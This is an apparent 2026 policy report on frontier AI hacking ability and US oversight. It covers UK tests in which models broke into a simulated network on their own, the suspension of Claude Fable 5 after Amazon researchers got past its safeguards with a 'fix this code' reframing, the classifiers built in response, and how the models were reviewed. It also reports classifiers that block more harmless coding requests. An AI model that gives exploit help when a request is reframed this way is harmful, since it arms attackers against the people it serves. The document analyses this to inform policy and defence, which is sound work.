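The models received only a goal and control of the research area's Windows computers. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

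The setup error makes the result harder to interpret. AISI intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a router error let them reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions next time.

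Nobody was monitoring the network, and a competent security team might well have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The computers lacked the latest security updates, and the network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

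AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve their results. But it would be wrong to apply it to attacks on real companies, because the setup error and the lack of defenders made this network easier to attack than AISI intended or than a well-run company's network would be.

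*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a useful outside check by Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though "hardened" evidently covers a wide range.

These results bear on OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is fairly close to the second description. A result from one simulated network without defenders can't settle whether Astra reaches the Critical level, but it makes OpenAI's caution look justified.

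### Why cyber claims are easier to check than biological ones

Software can check most of the evidence for a claim about cyberattack capabilities. An exploit either works or fails, and standard tools can confirm that a program has a memory error. When Anthropic sent Firefox 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were genuine. Finding a zero-day also shows that the model did not memorise the solution, because nobody had published one.

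Testers can also repeat the attack itself safely and cheaply on an isolated copy of a network. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost around $2,000, and twelve successes out of twelve give 95% confidence that the model would succeed more than about 70% of the time under the same conditions. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was far slower and still inconclusive, and it had to use a harmless virus because the real experiment would be unethical.

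The models in AISI's tests carried out the whole attack, so AISI did not need to measure how much they helped a person. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would take a trial with people, much as in biology. Safety claims also remain hard to check, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not beat Zero Energy but might have with better elicitation.

### From a test network to real harm

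A successful test measures the chance that a model completes an attack under set conditions. Real-world damage also depends on how many people try, whether they can get a model without working safeguards, how they first get into a network, and whether anyone notices. It also depends on what they find there and how quickly the victim recovers. The same break-in might disrupt a company with good backups for a day but close a hospital for weeks.

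On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using free hacking programs built for security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers mostly relied on weak passwords and exposed systems. AI made these attacks faster and cheaper, so neglected systems that attackers might once have overlooked for years were now at risk within minutes.

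The victims included government bodies such as the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though the attack on the department does not appear to have exposed personal data. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* reports that when an American company was ready to give in to a group of hackers' demands, the group replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity. Stories like this suggest a large increase in attacks, but the NCSC gave no figure for it. The NCSC's annual count of 1,831 reported attacks, given in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, ends in August, just before the rise began.

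The harm the NCSC described was therefore different from the one Anthropic had warned about most in April. Withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented attacks that used other models and old weaknesses. Better passwords and fewer exposed systems would have stopped many of them, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience. Anthropic's warning may still have been right, because the NCSC can describe only the attacks it learns about, and a spy agency with a new zero-day would try hard to keep its use secret. AI has also found new flaws in important software. In late October governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical ones in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

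Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as warning that the Zero Energy result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He said it was also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, and advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

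## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes the order as the US government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

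Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public because it believed the safeguards kept users from accessing the model's hacking abilities. The government accepted Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous but came to doubt that the safeguards worked.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

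*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

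Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

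Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. A source close to the company, cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said it never refused to fix anything.

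Anthropic did not withdraw the models by the deadline; they were still online that evening. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to repair them. Amodei told officials that the jailbreak was narrow, and an official could have taken that as a refusal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

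Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

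### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code." The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

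Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and test it. But the same output can help an attacker, because a fix reveals where the flaw was, and a script that checks whether the flaw is gone may have to try to trigger it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

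Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

The administration described a far more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. The government published no evidence for either statement. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the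 jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report endangered nobody, since anyone could have obtained them elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what other people could do with the technique. The vulnerabilities were already known or deliberately planted, and a test easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to pass cannot show how much better Fable 5 might do on harder code. Stanislav Fort's experiment with small models in April had a similar weakness, though at that time the sceptics pointed to weaker models and Anthropic claimed a unique capability. A better test would use "fix this code" on complex programs with undiscovered flaws and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models.

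An administration official partly answered Anthropic's comparison, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This makes some sense, because a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. But the official did not define the bar, and other developers needed to know where it was because GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

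### What CAISI is said to have concluded

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could have settled some of this. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, the company being regulated, published this summary of CAISI's opinion on the day it got its models back.

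If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the department. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have judged the risks to be greater in early June, or the department may have acted on other advice. The department could have settled the question by publishing even a short summary of the evaluation.

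Strong safeguards can still fail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 describes a jailbreak by the UK institute. The institute's researchers needed hours to make it work on single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but thought someone probably would eventually.

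### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well the classifier would work against someone who knew about it and tried to evade it.

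Fable 5's classifiers already blocked ambiguous requests, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, as well as clearly dangerous ones. They also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic had made this margin larger than for any earlier model so that a jailbreak that got past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material. It regards the Amazon finding as a jailbreak that reached only such material.

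The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier's benefits outweigh this drawback. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about the first point, at least for the exact technique, and right about the second.

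When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. An attacker working on easy code therefore loses almost nothing. The classifier helps only if Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 could not, and Anthropic's comparison did not rule that out.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the confusion arose partly because there was no agreed standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the dispute who thought such a standard might have prevented the export controls. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

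Anthropic did not score the Amazon finding in its proposal, but the public facts allow a rough score. The table gives two scores because the result depends on whose description of the jailbreak is correct.

| Criterion | What it measures | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the user gets beyond existing tools | Low: weaker models gave the same results | High: it opened the model's full hacking abilities |
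| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works for | Low to medium: several flaws, but similar tasks | High: it worked across the model's hacking abilities |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort an attack then takes | Medium: a simple prompt, then several manual steps | Medium to high: the model could do more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily others could find the technique | High: three ordinary words | High: three ordinary words |

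Anthropic's proposal has no rule for combining the scores. A plain average would rate the finding as moderately serious even if Anthropic's account of it is correct, because the prompt is easy to discover. That seems wrong, since a jailbreak that gives people nothing new does little harm no matter how many people know it. It would make more sense to consider capability gain first and let the other criteria raise the severity only if there is some gain.

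The scale would have shown both sides of the June dispute that they mainly disagreed about capability gain, though it would not have ended the dispute. They could have tested capability gain together in a few days.

The regulated company wrote these criteria and also ran the comparison that produces the low score for capability gain. A developer facing a shutdown has an incentive to choose easy problems. The criteria themselves do not look slanted. CNAS independently proposed four similar ones: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. But CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models.

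That would be a better arrangement if the government could staff it. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI plan, Axios reports.

### A private letter under export law

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. He used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish it or consult anyone outside government first. Kessler told the House hearing that the letter also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

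The department had fairly regularly sent letters like this to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that those letters required licences for dealings with specific customers, mostly in China, and often preceded a broader public rule.

The June letter had no such limits. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including a hospital in Manchester.

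He could apply the order to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" concept. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign engineers without permanent residency, including some who might have helped fix the problem.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the model's weights. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked this power.

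The department has two possible replies. It could argue that access amounts to a release because a rival can "distil" a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to something like their source code. Rozenshtein sets out the other reply, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information necessary to develop hacking tools. This theory is more promising, but it would justify restricting those answers more easily than banning all foreign use.

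Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Both commented before the strongest details of the legal debate were public. The sceptical view now looks stronger where ordinary users are concerned, though the department could probably control the weights. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

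### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments on 30 June. It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

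Much of this extended work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years, but stopping could now bring back the controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter lifting them, report that he reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Those commitments are voluntary in name, but they now resemble the conditions of a privately negotiated licence. Other developers cannot read the full terms and do not know whether they would get the same ones.

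When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary review system that President Trump had set up on 2 June, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". S&P Global also quotes his view that more regulation does not mean more national security, which seems inconsistent with an order that shut down a product for 18 days.

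### Fast action or published reasons?

There is a good case for letting the government act quickly. Anthropic had said publicly that this model could attack computers better than almost anyone, and then offered a version of it to hundreds of millions of people. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if the safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the risk could be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology. An official who hears of such a jailbreak from Amazon cannot know within an hour whether it is trivial. If it is serious, attackers could use it during a week of consultation, whereas a company can recover from a mistaken suspension.

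Publishing a working jailbreak would invite people to try it, so some secrecy is reasonable, but that does not justify withholding the reasons from the company that has to fix the problem. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The secrecy also did not last, since Fortune (2026) published the three words on 15 June.

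Written reasons would also have shown how poorly the order matched the danger. The order barred only foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, although a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take a different version away from vetted partners. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because of the earlier dispute over the South Korean company, but Lutnick did not say. Defenders in the United States and abroad lost a tool for finding security flaws, and European politicians began to describe American models as something Washington could switch off.

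The government had published nothing that could rule out a worse motive than security. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied that the dispute and the controls were connected, and his denial has some support because the controls ended once Anthropic had added a classifier. But Senator Mark Warner, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns were really behind the order.

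Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic objected that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is probably right, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. The objection supports setting a better standard rather than leaving the decision to developers, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

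Milder responses were possible. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government relies on blunt tools because it lacks proportionate remedies. CNAS suggests starting with a patch for the specific jailbreak, then moving to broader repairs, access only for users with verified identities, and finally a shutdown. In June, officials could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days while CAISI tested how much it unlocked.

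A law could let the government suspend a model immediately in a real emergency, but require officials to give the developer their evidence the same day and publish a summary within a week. The suspension would lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, so the government would not have to publish a jailbreak to justify acting on it.

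## Voluntary federal review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary process for the government to test frontier models before release and included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Before the end of June, officials were individually approving the first customers for OpenAI's newest model.

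### What Trump ordered

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave three agencies 60 days to set up the review system: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

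They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Trump separately told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had left out small defenders like these.

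The order deals only with hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have exclusive access to the model.

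Under the clause on licensing, "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that Trump could not have imposed one by order without a statute to base it on, and he cited none. The clause limits only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick therefore did not breach the order when he used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic on 12 June, after which the company's product went offline.

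### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony that morning, while some of the invited executives were travelling to it, and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him since the previous evening.

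Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system that slowed releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked Trump to go further and have the government approve powerful models before release. The Commerce Department was also fighting to keep its lead role in testing, which the intelligence agencies were trying to take over.

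The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. It is nearly identical to the order Trump signed 12 days later, including the clause against mandatory licensing. The one important difference is that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30. Some AI companies had wanted an even shorter period, such as 14 days, The Portland Medium reported.

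Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 made it less burdensome but did not answer Sacks's main objection, because any company that was afraid to refuse a review would be just as afraid to refuse a shorter one.

A 30-day review is probably long enough to test a model's hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days to beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. But the institute had spent months preparing that network, so a short review works only if the tests are ready before the model arrives. Thirty days would be far too short for a biology trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

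### The first case: GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework was finished. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

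The limited release began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the government's role more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people defending computer systems, among others.

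There was little dispute about what the model could do. OpenAI said that Sol, the largest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text, but that it fell short of the Critical level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The British institute later found that Sol failed every attempt at its hardest network, which is consistent with OpenAI's assessment.

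As with Fable 5, the open question was whether the safeguards would hold. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead, and a White House official who denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

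Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The administration had also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether the review fixed serious weaknesses or trivial ones. The delay was at least much less disruptive than the suspension of Fable 5, because it lasted 13 days and nobody had yet built a business or a hospital system around GPT-5.6.

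### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said it had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials decided not to publish it, although Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

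Most public information comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The table lists their accounts alongside the order and the GPT-5.6 case.

| | Executive order | GPT-5.6 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability | "Mythos-like" capability | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
| Testers | Several agencies design the tests | CAISI | Officials from several agencies |
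| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to partners | 13 days between limited and public release, plus earlier previews | Up to 30 days before release |
| Early users | Company and government choose together | About 20 partners, with government approval | Not public |
| Decision to release | No government approval required | OpenAI's, after talks with officials | Not public |

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and "employees" have limited use of them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, though it could mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the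 review would also restrict companies' internal use of new models, which many earlier proposals for regulation did not cover.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. On risk alone, they have a stronger case for inclusion than closed models, because a review before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models most worry the administration, would probably not submit them to the NSA, but that is no reason to leave out open models from American companies.

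Smaller American developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares open-weight companies a delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has reviewed. They also object that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), but a company that was not invited cannot find out whether its next model might be covered or how to apply for a review.

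Publishing the criteria would remove much of this disadvantage without revealing how the NSA tests a model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities is reasonable and cites American export rules as a precedent. For decades, those rules have publicly specified which encryption and computer hardware they cover, in terms such as key length and processor speed, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy wants the same for AI, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

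Companies could train or present their models to stay just below a published threshold. That is a reason to keep the exact test questions secret, but not to hide the kinds of ability that lead to a review, how long the review can last or who qualifies as a trusted partner. De Mooy notes that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown. One open question was whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer matters to the British institute, which has published far more about these models' hacking abilities than CAISI has. Google said in July that it had given the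 government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that was before the framework was complete. Without the text, nobody outside the process can compare a later release with the terms the developer agreed to.

### Who does the testing

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. So the government already had a working system of voluntary tests when Trump signed his order, which does not name CAISI.

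One reason to bring in the NSA was that CAISI's experts, Kahn reports, do not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking. An NSA analyst might recognise that a model has rediscovered a foreign government's secret technique. But the NSA also looks for software flaws to use against other countries, so it has an offensive as well as a defensive interest in a model that finds them. CAISI is better placed to explain its findings to the public, if the administration lets it.

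CAISI's $15 million budget is less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress thinks it needs, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The shortfall suggests that CAISI would struggle if several companies submitted models in the same month. Reviews would take longer or become shallower, and companies would have little reason to wait because the system is voluntary. The shortfall does not show that the tests of GPT-5.6 were inadequate, since the estimate covers all of CAISI's duties under the administration's AI plan.

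The government is short of AI experts as well as money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. One who did, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to run CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because officials distrusted his ties to Anthropic. Regulators have good reason to worry about conflicts of interest, but nearly everyone who knows how to test frontier models has worked for one of the companies that build them. Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, which makes working there even less attractive.

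### Licensing in all but name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". Although no single step amounts to licensing, it says, the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic showed every developer what could happen to a company that resisted, and OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks later.

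Critics on the right agree. By the day GPT-5.6's limited release began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order as establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Biden had required developers to share safety test results with the government, a requirement Trump scrapped.

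The White House says it neither approves nor disapproves releases. An official told Axios in July that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post about the order in which the White House denied overseeing models at all, saying such oversight "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

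Federal review was legally voluntary, since no statute required OpenAI to wait for anyone before releasing a model. Fear alone does not explain the company's cooperation. OpenAI had supported the order in May and was already discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. It also had a commercial reason to avoid releasing a model that criminals might quickly misuse.

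The White House's answer is much less convincing as a description of what happened. OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed its plans at the government's request and went ahead only after officials had finished their tests. Even before the order, the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, although it did not examine OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 as closely. For these models, government consent worked much like a licence. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker, because two companies' experience over a few months might reflect alarm about Mythos more than a settled policy.

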